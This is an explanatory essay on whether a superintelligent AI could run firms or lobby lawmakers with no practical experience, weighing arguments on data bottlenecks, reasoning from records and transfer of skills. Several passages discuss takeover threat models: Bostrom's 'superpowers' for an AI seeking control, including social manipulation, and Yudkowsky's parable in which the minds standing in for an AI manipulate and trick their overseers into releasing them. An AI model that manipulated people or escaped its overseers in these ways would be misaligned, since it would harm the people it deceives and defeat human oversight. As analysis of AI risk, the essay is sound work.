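# Could a superintelligent AI run companies or influence legislation without real-world experience?

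## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built one. Writers who describe how one might endanger people usually have it do something practical, such as making money, running companies or getting laws changed. They often don't explain where it would have learned to do these things.

Suppose a laboratory has trained an AI that beats every human at mathematics and programming. The board of a large manufacturer makes one copy chief executive, and a lobbying firm tells another to get a bill passed. The chief executive must decide whether to sell a product at a loss to gain market share, and must work out whether the head of sales opposes the plan because it is bad or because she would lose a bonus. The lobbyist must find out which members of a committee might change their votes and what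 each would want in return. Both copies have read more about business and politics than any person could in a lifetime, but neither has worked in either field. People who have thought hard about AI disagree about whether the copies would do well and, if they did badly at first, how long they would need to learn.

The disagreement is older than today's chatbots. In May 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published *That Alien Message*, a story about how much a fast, clever mind could infer from very little data. That September the technology writer Kevin Kelly attacked the belief that intelligence alone solves problems, in *Thinkism*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* followed in 2014. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubted that an AI would have much advantage as a long-term leader. The computer scientists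 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor classed AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In May 2026 Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argued in *The Goodhart Singularity* that an AI cannot learn most skills without leaving the data centre. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought took a more optimistic view of AI's learning ability in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, published in September 2026.

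### What "without real-world data" can mean

Taken literally, "without real-world experience" describes a mind with no information about the world. No company is building that. Every large language model is first trained on an enormous quantity of human writing, so it can explain what a shareholder is and how a bill becomes law. Even Yudkowsky, whose essay credits pure thought with about as much power as anyone in this literature does, assumes some observation. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. A mind with no information could not manage a firm, but nobody in this debate claims that it could.

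On a more realistic reading, the AI has plenty of writing about business and politics but no practice at either. Reed remarks that there is "no Github for closing a Series B". GitHub is a website where programmers keep their code and the history of changes to it, and a Series B is a young company's second large round of outside investment. A programmer's work is text, so an archive of code contains the work itself, whereas an archive of articles about fundraising contains mostly advice and anecdotes. It leaves out the calls that went badly and the investor who stopped answering. Real-world data here means records of what happened when someone acted, as distinct from writing about it.

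The line between the two is blurry in places. Company accounts, share prices and roll-call votes record what happened when people acted, and an AI can read them, but they tend to give the result without the steps that led to it. For example, Davidson notes that an AI company may hold finished financial models in Excel but no record of how anyone built them. Money can fill some of these gaps. He points to reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build such models as demonstrations, but nobody can commission a few hundred mergers in the same way.

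An AI might be released with no practice at running anything and then learn on the job, as people do, from its customers, employees and rivals. Reed raises this as an objection to his own view, since an AI that could learn at superhuman speed after release would not need to know everything beforehand. He doubts that anyone could develop that ability without a varied set of real problems to test it on, while Davidson thinks that digital tasks and a few real ones would be enough. The dispute is therefore over whether reading can replace practice, and whether an AI that starts without practice could catch up so fast that the lack hardly mattered.

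### Competence, learning speed and power

Being good at a job from the start, learning it quickly and having the power to do it are different things, and people often have one without the others. A veteran executive who moves to a rival in the same industry is competent on the first day. A bright outsider may need a year to learn the job but end up better at it. An heir who owns most of a company's shares has power even if he can't read a balance sheet, while a brilliant adviser has very little if nobody listens.

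Reed and Davidson agree on more than their titles suggest once we separate competence on arrival from learning speed. Davidson expects a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems accelerate AI progress by improving AI software, without much more hardware. He defends the resulting system's ability to learn, but grants that AI companies will at first lack data on how to perform most real-world tasks, and that the system may not immediately replace workers in every job. Reed doesn't rule out superintelligence, but he thinks it has to come through slow and expensive contact with the world. The two would therefore expect something fairly similar on the chief executive's first morning at the manufacturer, but would disagree about how quickly the chief executive would learn over the following months.

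Power needs separate treatment because skill does not automatically bring it. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* summarises Bostrom's chapter on the subject, which names six "superpowers" that could matter to an AI bent on taking control, among them strategising, social manipulation and economic productivity. A skill counts only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilisation, so an AI that was merely a better chief executive than anyone alive would fall well short. According to the same summary, strong AI research skills might allow an AI to build its own social skills, which is an important step in the argument. The guide also reports an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thought Bostrom had simply assumed that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis pointed out that brains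 grew a great deal before humans appeared, without a matching gain in power.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their 2025 companion to the essay, arguing that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. The two halves of the opening case differ in this respect. The manufacturer's board has already given the AI authority (though Barak and Edelman doubt that a savvy board would do so blindly), and the remaining question is how well the AI would use it. The lobbyist cannot vote, so however well it understands the committee, it depends on legislators who are free to refuse.

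Skill and power reinforce each other. An AI that was good at persuasion could gain allies, and one with authority over a company would get the practice it had lacked. But claims about skill and claims about power still need separate evidence, because an AI could learn fast and be a good strategist while institutions refused to give it power.

### How an AI system learns

Pretraining is the first stage of training a language model. The model receives a passage of text and predicts the next word or piece of a word, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. Given the words "The board rejected the bid because the price was too", a model that has processed enough business journalism will predict "low". The model learns a great deal about takeovers this way, although it has never made a bid. Reed doubts that even perfect prediction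 of a biography by Robert Caro, whose books describe how politicians gain and use power, would give a model the ability to become president.

In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a score, and training makes the actions that scored well more likely. Chris Barber and JS Denain (2026), who interviewed 18 people in and around the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe a common exercise. The model gets faulty code and tests that the code fails. It attempts a repair, and an automatic grader runs the tests. The model learns from differences between attempts, so it has nothing to learn from if all of them pass or all of them fail. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 tries. A computer can run 128 attempts at the same repair at once, whereas a company makes a given acquisition only once and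 may wait years to find out whether it was a mistake.

A training environment is the software setting in which the model makes its attempts. One example from Barber and Denain is a copy of the Airbnb website with simulated listings, where the task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom place in a given city on given dates. Their interviewees mostly put the price of making a single task at $200 to $2,000. Mathematics and coding tasks came first, but demand is growing for office work such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. So AI systems already practise some of the clerical work of business. When people say that an AI has never practised running a company, they mean it hasn't practised making the decisions that this clerical work supports.

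Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. According to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more driving data for its cars. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI, assumes an extreme version of this contrast in its model, in which human labour is more productive where data on a task are scarce and AI is more productive where they are abundant. This assumption shows why the executive's job looks hard for AI. A chief executive may make only a handful of decisions a year that determine the firm's fate, so an AI might get enough examples to learn from if it needs ten of each, but not if it needs a million.

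Transfer is the improvement that training on one task brings to a different task. A trained model is distinct from its learning algorithm, the procedure that produced it. As Davidson notes, a neural network trained on chess does badly at Go. AlphaZero, the game-playing system from Google DeepMind, used the same learning algorithm to master both games, but was trained separately for each. Much of the disagreement between Davidson and Reed is about whether either the trained skill or the learning algorithm would carry over from mathematics and programming to management. One founder who builds training environments told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but do not transfer as well to other capabilities.

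### Why the answer matters

If an AI can acquire the skills of an executive or a lobbyist inside a data centre, those skills could appear with little warning. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) take seriously the possibility that automated AI research will compress years of progress into months or less. Much of this could happen out of public view, they note, because AI companies use the relevant systems internally first. Some of the automation is already under way. They cite figures from Anthropic showing that AI did 1% of the company's research and development work on its own in March 2026, with people supervising only in broad terms, and 26% by August. But these figures cover AI research, and don't show how good the same systems would be at selling or negotiating.

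If the skills take years of deployment to learn, people would probably notice AI systems acquiring them. An AI company that wanted its systems to learn management would have to place them in firms, persuade those firms to share their data and wait for results, while employees, competitors and regulators could watch. Chan and colleagues consider a similar future possible, in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it becomes superhuman in general, and society has more time to respond. They expect the shortage of data to limit progress more in some fields than in others. An AI researcher can change a program and quickly test the result, whereas progress in biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback. They do not discuss management here, but a product launch that takes a year to succeed or fail seems closer to the biology case.

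Reed concludes that policymakers may be paying too much attention to what AI companies do internally, and too little to who holds data on real economic activity. That conclusion depends on how fast an AI system learns as well as on whether it starts out incompetent, because both affect how much warning a government gets. If a clumsy system takes five years to improve, a government has five years of failed product launches and botched lobbying to study, but if it takes six weeks, the government has only six weeks, and some of the failures may look like ordinary bad management.

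## What can be worked out from existing records by reasoning alone

An AI that has never run a company would still have an enormous number of written records to learn from. People often find things in old records that earlier readers missed, and a superintelligence would presumably find many more. If it could work out from these records what a chief executive needs to know, its lack of practice would matter less. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* is the best-known argument for the power of such reasoning.

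### The flickering stars

The story takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are a thousand times as common as in ours. One day the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, in a pattern that makes sense only from Earth. If a brightening star counts as a 1 and a dimming star as a 0, the changes form a stream of bits. The stream stops after a month and a half, at 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, which is less than many phone photographs.

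Analysts soon see that neighbouring groups of 32 bits differ in only a few places and that the pattern approximately repeats after 16,384 bits, which suggests a grid with 512 groups in each row. After years of work, two theories remain. One is that the grid is a projection of objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that changes step by step under a fixed rule. To guard against theories that only fit the data after the fact, scientists show bright students just the first 32 of the 256 rows and test how well the students' models predict the rest.

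Ten years later a second grid arrives. After reading 128 bits, scientists can tell that the five-dimensional theory fits and the automaton theories do not. They have to make major revisions to their physics after the third grid, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. The senders turn out to be aliens who are running our universe as a simulation. They are not very intelligent and think far more slowly than we do. Humanity studies their psychology, persuades them to grant internet access and tricks one of them into mixing the ingredients for nanomachines. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans. The humans are meant to represent the AI, and the aliens are meant to represent humanity.

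Yudkowsky accepts that inference has limits. One new bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with a quantity provides no information about it. But he objects to the assumption that these limits are anywhere near what people achieve. He compares them to the limit on a supernova's power output, which is still far too high for a flame-retardant suit to protect anyone.

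In the story, reasoning alone achieves less than the story's reputation suggests. It narrows the possibilities to two, and the humans need new data to decide between them. They also learn how to persuade the aliens partly by talking to them. But they need only about half an hour of contact by the aliens' clock, and this is the more worrying part of the argument for anyone who expects an inexperienced AI to stay harmless for long.

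### The falling apple

Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity as "a hypothesis under direct consideration" by the third frame, though perhaps ranked behind Newton's theory. He adds that one frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass. He argues that this is possible because the laws of physics are not very complicated and mathematicians had invented the necessary geometry before Einstein had a use for it.

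In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the claim in detail. The physicist grants that an AI could learn a great deal from the first few frames. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the AI could infer that it is a solid three-dimensional object, and from a third frame it could infer that the apple is speeding up. After that the returns diminish quickly, and the 21st frame adds almost nothing to the first twenty.

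A video of something falling contains little evidence about why it falls. In Newton's theory all masses attract one another, so two apples side by side should drift together. But the force between them is a few trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times as much. A webcam would show the two apples falling in parallel. titotal argues that this counts against Newton for a viewer who doesn't know that there is a planet below. Simpler explanations fit just as well. The camera may be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground may pull on everything with a constant force. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between two objects in a laboratory, he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts, a setup that nobody would record by accident. Near the end, titotal reveals that the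 apple and the grass that illustrate the post are computer animations, and that neither theory of gravity is in their code.

titotal takes Yudkowsky to be claiming that the AI would give the right theory a high probability, but allows that he may have meant only that the AI would think of it. On the weaker reading Yudkowsky seems to be right, since a mind that can list every short theory will have the true one on its list. The AI could then use the list to decide what to test. But a chief executive with forty explanations for falling sales, one of them correct, still has to choose which to act on, and titotal's objection is about that choice. titotal also concedes that no real AI would have so little to go on. Language models, for example, are trained on the work of Newton and Einstein and on thousands of accounts of why sales fall.

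### Thinking and finding out

Kelly wrote *Thinkism* against a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding within hours, orders proteins by email and has working nanotechnology a few days later. He expects "not much" to happen on the day after a smarter-than-human AI appears, and thinks the scenario confuses intelligence with work. He argues that nobody could discover how the human body works by reading every existing paper, because the papers do not contain the answer and the experiments needed to find it can go no faster than living cells. Computer simulations can run faster, but someone has to check them against the real process, which takes as long as that process does. Kelly goes too far when he adds that even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new without a particle collider, since physicists do find new things in old data. But his point about waiting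 for results also applies to business. If a firm's customers renew their contracts once a year, a chief executive who thinks a million times faster still finds out once a year whether they are satisfied.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, extended the argument to companies in *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023). He imagines a gifted physics student who reaches the frontier of the subject after twenty textbooks. Reading another 180 would not make her superhuman, because they would mostly repeat what she knows. He argues that new knowledge has to come from contact with the world. Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. Start-up founders likewise sell a crude early version of a product to test their guesses about what customers want.

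Lee put this objection to Bostrom, who replied that a smarter designer needs fewer trials. If one molecular structure depends on quantities nobody has measured, a superintelligence could search for another that works whatever their values are, much as Lego bricks fit together without being measured. Lee was not persuaded, because he thinks the idea is a small part of an invention and most of the remaining work needs human help. But Bostrom's reply also applies to management. A chief executive who doesn't know how many units will sell can rent a factory instead of building one, or offer refunds to customers who are unsure. These precautions cost money that a rival who knows the market doesn't have to spend.

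### How much a perfect reasoner could learn

Yudkowsky's standard for the perfect use of evidence is Solomonoff induction, a method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It predicts a stream of bits from an unknown process, which may involve chance, by taking a weighted average of the forecasts of every computer program that could describe the process. A program's starting weight halves with every additional bit of length, so a 20-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 30-bit one. As each new bit arrives, the programs that predicted it well gain weight at the expense of the others.

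Let $K$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the true process. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the method gives to bit number $t$ being a 1, and $q_t$ the true probability, given all the earlier bits. Then the total expected squared error has a limit, even over an infinite stream:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[(p_t-q_t)^2\right]\le\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K\approx 0.35\,K$$

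The version in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) is twice as large, plus a constant, because it adds up the errors on every possible symbol, and with bits the errors on 0 and 1 are equal. If $K$ is 1,000, the smaller limit is about 347. Each forecast that gave a probability of 50% to something certain would add 0.25 to the total, so the method could make fewer than 1,400 such forecasts in total.

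This is a strong guarantee for a method that starts with no knowledge, and it makes Yudkowsky's confidence easier to understand. But it helps most when the process is simple and the stream is long. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Marcus Hutter, a leading theorist of the method, says the result justifies using it on "long sequences of low complexity". A thousand bits is about 125 characters of text. The laws of physics may be short, but a description of a manufacturer's customers, staff and competitors would surely be much longer. If it took a billion bits, the bound would allow a total error of 347 million, and the firm could go bankrupt long before the error reached that limit.

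Real systems can at best approximate the method, which Hutter describes as uncomputable in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*. It needs the output of every possible program, and no general procedure can tell which programs will eventually produce something and which will run forever.

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows how much a small imperfection can increase a predictor's error. The imperfection, $\eta$, is the predictor's average extra loss compared with the ideal. Averaged over all processes, with simple ones counting for more, the extra prediction error is also of order $\eta$. For a single process, it can grow in proportion to $\eta\,2^K$, where $K$ is the process's complexity in bits. If $\eta$ is a hundredth of a bit and $K$ is only 20, that is about 10,000, while the ideal predictor's error is of order 20 (ignoring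 constant factors). To prove this, Li and Teng take a process that opens with a very improbable sequence and replace the predictor's forecasts after that opening with coin flips. This barely affects average performance because the opening is so rare, but when it does occur, the predictor keeps guessing for a long time.

Li and Teng think this helps explain why AI models can do well on benchmarks but badly in rare situations. They describe a worst case, and a real model might not fail so badly. Still, the decisions that ruin companies are often ones with few precedents, such as how to respond to a hostile takeover bid during a strike.

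### Facts that left no trace

Solomonoff's guarantee concerns the next item in a stream, and does not cover facts that never affect the stream. For these there is a separate theorem, the data processing inequality. Let $W$ be the fact of interest, $X$ the available records and $Y$ anything that someone computes from those records. The mutual information $I(X;W)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $W$. In the form that Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give, the theorem is

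$$I(Y;W)\le I(X;W).$$

Processing the records cannot make them more informative about the fact. Suppose the head of sales opposes the AI chief executive's plan, perhaps only because of her bonus. If her emails, calendar and all other records would look the same whatever her reason, then the mutual information between her motive and the records, $I(X;W)$, is zero, and no analysis will reveal her motive. But if she opened the bonus rules on the company's intranet the night before the meeting, the records contain a clue, and a superintelligence might notice it where a human would not.

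Reasoning can be more useful than the inequality suggests. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and learned to beat every human by playing against itself. Its network ended up with megabytes of knowledge about openings and tactics, yet standard information theory implies that it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the learning algorithm are both short. Finzi and colleagues attribute this paradox to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could see the best move immediately from the rules, but anyone else has to compute it, and so gains knowledge they could not use before.

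Finzi and colleagues propose a measure called epiplexity, which is roughly the amount of structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. In one experiment, they trained language models to predict the result of running a cellular automaton for 48 steps on a row of 64 cells, using three equally short rules. The models quickly learned to predict rule 15, because its behaviour is repetitive. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output looks random to any observer without enormous computing power. Rule 54 produced a mixture of randomness and structure, and the models kept improving on it as they were given more computation. Business and political records presumably contain material of all three kinds, and a much more powerful reasoner would benefit only from the kind that resembles rule 54. Finzi and colleagues also warn that high epiplexity does not mean that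 the structure is useful for any particular task.

### Why mathematics needs no further data

Mathematics shows how far computation can go when no relevant fact is missing. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Finding the proof required no new observations of the world. It consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematical library, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran his own check, which found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude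 proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Six weeks earlier, OpenAI had published 372 results on open problems in mathematics. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). The Riemann proof required much more human help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), a digest of the coverage, notes that Alpöge guided Claude for months.

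Some of these results contain ideas that were not in the literature. OpenAI's model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, and Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). This is evidence against Lee's comparison with the physics student, from which he concluded that AI would level off near human performance on many tasks once it had absorbed what people know. In mathematics, AI absorbed that knowledge and then went beyond it. Lee could fairly answer that mathematics resembles chess, which he had treated as an exception because its rules are simple and leave nothing hidden.

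One of Lee's readers had already objected that the whole world is like chess in this respect, because it also follows fairly simple rules, those of physics. But a chess player can see the entire board. To calculate from physics what a market will do, an AI would need to know the present state of everyone in it, which no record contains, and chaos would soon make the forecast wrong anyway. A manager also lacks the complete set of axioms that a mathematician starts a proof with, and has to infer even the rules of the market from records that other people made for other purposes.

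### A price rise that the records cannot settle

Suppose a company has charged $10 for a product in most weeks and $12 in the others. It has sold 1,000 units in every week at $10 and 1,200 in every week at $12. The new chief executive wants to know what would happen if it charged $12 in a week when it would normally charge $10.

In one model, buyers take a high price as a sign of quality, and sales are 100 times the price in dollars. This gives 1,000 units at $10 and 1,200 at $12, as in the records. In another model, buyers dislike high prices, but former managers raised the price whenever demand was strong. Sales are then $D - 150P$, where $P$ is the price in dollars and $D$ is the strength of demand, which is 2,500 in a quiet week and 3,000 in a busy one. A quiet week at $10 again gives 1,000 units, and a busy week at $12 gives 1,200. The two models fit the records equally well but give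 different predictions for a quiet week at $12. The first predicts sales of 1,200 units and revenue of $14,400. The second predicts 700 units and $8,400, which is less than the $10,000 the company takes in now.

Another century of similar records would not help, because the models' predictions differ only for something the company has never done. Even Solomonoff's method could forecast sales perfectly for as long as managers kept to their old pricing habits, without revealing which model was right. The company can find out by isolating the variable, as titotal describes in physics. If it charges $12 in a few randomly chosen shops during a quiet week, it will have an answer within days.

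Outside knowledge can sometimes replace the experiment. An AI that knew any economics would suspect the second model, because most things sell less when they cost more. It might look for a week in which a clerk had typed the wrong price, or notice that all the $12 weeks fell just before Christmas. But economics gives the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. The records would look the same if each extra dollar drove away 50 buyers instead of 150, and demand before the effect of price was 1,500 in quiet weeks and 1,800 in busy ones. The company would then sell 900 units in a quiet week at $12 and take $10,800, so raising the price would increase revenue. Without the clerk's mistake or similar evidence, the AI could not tell what to charge, however well it understood the problem.

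### What a firm's records contain, imply and lack

Public records contain much of what a chief executive has to know. They include company law, accounting rules, tariffs, commodity prices, competitors' published accounts and a great deal of advice about management.

A patient reader can infer much more by combining the records. An AI might use a rival's accounts, job advertisements and planning applications to infer where the rival means to build its next factory and roughly what its products will cost to make. The AI lobbyist could compare past votes with the main employers in each district to guess which committee members have most to lose from the bill. Superior reasoning should help most with this kind of inference, and Yudkowsky may well be right that people have used only a small fraction of the available information. But nobody has measured how much remains, and the pricing example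 shows that an answer can seem to be in the data when it isn't.

Other information is missing altogether. Private intentions, such as the lowest price a supplier would accept, may never be recorded. Lee argues, citing the economist Friedrich Hayek, that people and firms all over the world hold much of the most valuable economic knowledge in their memories and private databases. The board could give the AI chief executive the company's emails and sales figures on its first day, but the supplier would not hand over its own records, and the legislators whom the lobbyist has to win over would not hand over theirs.

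Tacit know-how is harder to obtain because the people who have it often can't explain it. A foreman may hear that a press is about to fail without being able to describe the sound. He has never written down what he knows, so the AI would need microphones on the factory floor and a few breakdowns to learn it.

An AI cannot discover preferences that people have not yet formed. A shopper who has never seen a product has no settled view of what she would pay for it, and a legislator may not know how he will vote until his constituents start calling. An AI can estimate both from how similar people behaved in the past, but to learn more, it has to make the offer and wait for the reply.

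## Whether skill at other tasks carries over to business and politics

People usually bring useful skills to a new job. An army officer who joins a manufacturer already knows how to plan and how to handle a resentful subordinate, and can learn the rest on the job. An AI chief executive that had never managed anything might likewise use what it had learned from mathematics, programming and games.

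### A job with too few examples

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguished two ways of making an AI capable, which he saw as ends of a spectrum. Developers can train a system on each task they want it to do, as they had done for Go and the video game StarCraft. Or they can build a system that can do new tasks by generalising from its experience of others. His example was GPT-2, a language model that had learned only to predict text but set records on many other language tests.

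Ngo expected training an AI directly on a task to work well where data are plentiful, as in driving, but to struggle with a job like chief executive. A chief executive sets a company's direction, hires people and writes speeches, and the right choices depend on the industry, the firm's culture, its rivals and the government, and on how these will change over decades. Reinforcement learning often takes billions of steps even on much simpler tasks, and there have been far too few chief executives to supply that many examples. Ngo thought an enormous effort to train an AI this way might still succeed, but that an AI able to generalise from other tasks would succeed sooner. Such an AI might learn how to plan and how to learn by following instructions in a simulated world quite unlike ours, then adapt quickly to a real company. He added that it would have to generalise far better than the reinforcement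 learning systems of the time.

Richard Ngo explained why he links generality to scarce data in a 2022 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*. A system that works in a narrow field can memorise rules of thumb, but one that faces many kinds of situation, very long tasks or very little data has to learn more from less information. A chief executive faces all three of these conditions at once.

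### The argument from evolution

Ngo's main reason for thinking that an AI could generalise this well is that people do. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Evolution did not select human brains for running companies, since no companies existed.
2. Some people nevertheless run companies well, after fairly little practice at it.
3. So a mind shaped by other tasks can learn to run a company with little practice, and an AI trained on other tasks might do the same.

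The premises are hard to dispute, but they leave out much of what a new chief executive starts with. Ngo himself says that evolution gave humans rapid learning, senses, control of the body and social skills. He told Filan that humans have an advantage at expanding into new areas, gathering resources, hunting and fighting, and are not very specialised for mathematics or economics. Running a company is somewhat like gathering resources and fighting off rivals, and politics is probably even more like winning support in a small band of hunters. An AI trained mainly on mathematics and programming would be strong in areas where people are weak, but it might lack abilities that most people take for granted, such as noticing that the head of sales has gone quiet.

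Human mathematics is better evidence for Ngo's conclusion. Our ancestors on the savannah had no use for algebraic geometry, but some people today are good at it with much the same brain. A learner can evidently acquire skills very different from those it evolved or was trained for.

People learned the rest during their own lives. A new chief executive aged 45 has been awake for about 260,000 hours and has spent many of them bargaining, persuading and misjudging people, first at home and later at work. This practice came with real feedback, though none of it was at running a company. Ngo counts childhood as part of the training, and says that it includes detailed knowledge of modern society. An AI gets much of that knowledge from pretraining, but it does so by reading about other people's misjudgements, without feedback on its own.

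Ngo also considered whether general intelligence depended on some peculiarity of the ancestral world. Some people have suggested that it needed a social arms race, in which our ancestors had to keep outwitting one another. He thought that developers could recreate most such conditions in artificial environments. He may be right, but someone would still have to create those environments. The human example is good evidence that a general learner is possible, but weaker evidence that training on mathematics and code will produce one.

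### Reed's case for practice

Reed believes that AI models become good at what they practise, and that little of this skill carries over to other tasks. He notes that a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. He also looks at how AI companies spend their money. According to Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments, an engineer spends about a week on each one to correct a single failure noticed in a leading model. Reed argues that if skills transferred well, the companies would not have to acquire them one at a time, and would have shown better evidence of transfer by now. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a week of an engineer's time is cheap for an AI company and might be worth paying for even if transfer would eventually have fixed the same fault.

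His main argument is that the written record of most jobs, unlike that of programming, is commentary on the work instead of the work itself. His example is Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude can write persuasively about the game but isn't great at playing it, because training has rewarded advice that looks good instead of strategies that win. He compares the usual way of training language models for most jobs to training AlphaZero on chess commentary. Business writing is, if anything, a less complete record than chess commentary, which usually includes the moves.

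AI companies hope to overcome shortages of data by improving sample efficiency, but Reed argues that this cannot help where the relevant data do not exist. If a job takes a million examples to learn and only 5,000 are available, an AI that needs a thousandth as many can learn it, but with no examples it still can't. Reed thinks most jobs are in the position programming would be in if the internet had never existed. He guesses that getting AI to today's level at programming would then have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour.

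Some of the work in business and politics is preserved in text. A parliamentary debate is an attempt to persuade, and the transcript records it word for word. Court filings and published contracts are also the work itself rather than descriptions of it. But lobbyists have their most useful conversations in private, and the transcript of a debate rarely shows why a member changed her vote.

A sceptic on an online forum quantified a similar objection to current methods. A language model learning from text can correct itself at every word, and the sceptic estimated that it had had about a quadrillion chances to do so. (The true figure is probably much lower, but the argument works equally well with a trillion.) To learn strategy in the same way, an AI would need a similar number of cases in which somebody tried a plan and saw the result. Running a company on one business plan for three months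 would supply one case. Another user replied that the AI could read about a huge number of plans and why people thought they had failed, and asked what an army of people with IQs of 180 could devise from that material over thousands of years. The sceptic answered that this assumed a superintelligence already existed, when the question was whether one could be built.

The sceptic's calculation also assumes that a business plan is equivalent to a word and that nothing learned elsewhere would reduce the number of plans required. No human executive has seen a trillion business plans, or even ten thousand. The sceptic was willing to reconsider if AI systems needed less and less data to reach the same accuracy.

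### A learning algorithm that could go anywhere

Davidson, in his essay for Forethought, accepts much of what Reed says about trained models. He writes that what models learn by reinforcement learning still seems to generalise only to a limited extent. But he thinks Reed's conclusion doesn't follow, because a data centre could produce a better learning algorithm instead of a model that already knows every job. An AI with that algorithm would then learn management on the job, from about as many examples as a person needs, or fewer.

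Davidson's evidence is that learning algorithms developed for one field have worked well in others. AlphaZero's algorithm is one example. Another is the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, which was developed to process text but also works for images, sound and controlling robots. Similarly, a trained physicist can't practise medicine, but the same brain could have learned medicine instead of physics. He concludes that an algorithm developed in one field will probably work in very different ones, unless it looks highly specialised.

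Of these examples, only the human brain shows that one learner can both work across many fields and learn from few examples, and the plan requires a chief executive that can do both. AlphaZero needed millions of games to master each board game, and Transformers need large amounts of data in every field where people use them. Davidson admits that it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved over time, so he also suggests other routes. A model can learn from material in its input without any change to its internal numbers, and this already takes far fewer examples than training. AI systems could also write extra practice material based on a small amount of real data, or search for new methods.

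Reed doubts that researchers could tell which of two learning algorithms was better without a varied set of real problems. He notes that evolution had such a set.

Davidson draws the opposite lesson from evolution. Human learning evolved for life on the savannah, without selection for reading or engineering, whereas an AI company can test how well a learning algorithm transfers to new tasks and try again if it does poorly. He proposes developing an algorithm on mathematics and coding, then checking how quickly it learns unrelated digital tasks, such as playing *World of Warcraft*, using specialised accounting software and navigating an antiquated government computer system. The company would add a few real-world tasks and keep only the algorithms that did well across the whole range.

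Such a range would give Reed some of the variety he asks for, but it might leave out the features that make management difficult. Suppose one algorithm learns an accounting program from ten examples and another needs fifty, so the company keeps the faster one. Error messages in accounting software appear at once and are nearly always true, but bad news reaches the manufacturer's boardroom months late, often from people with a reason to disguise it. The slower algorithm might do better there because it adjusts less to each new piece of information. A few real tasks could reveal this if they lasted long enough and involved people with something to hide. Reed also doubts how well a simulation could imitate such conditions.

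### An AI that learns as people do

Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks both sides tend to picture the wrong kind of AI. He says that people who work on language models, when asked how an AI might come to run a restaurant, describe a research project in which someone trains a model on emails and files from many successful restaurants, or builds a simulated restaurant for it to practise in. Human owners open a restaurant and work out how to run it without any such project.

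Byrnes expects a future type of AI to do the same, using a learning algorithm that is closer to the brain's and continually changes the system as it acts. His evidence is that the human cortex consists of a similar structure repeated about 100 million times, which he takes as a sign that one general procedure underlies vision, language, science and business. He also points out that a person given the controls of an unfamiliar robot improves within hours, without anyone having to design a new brain.

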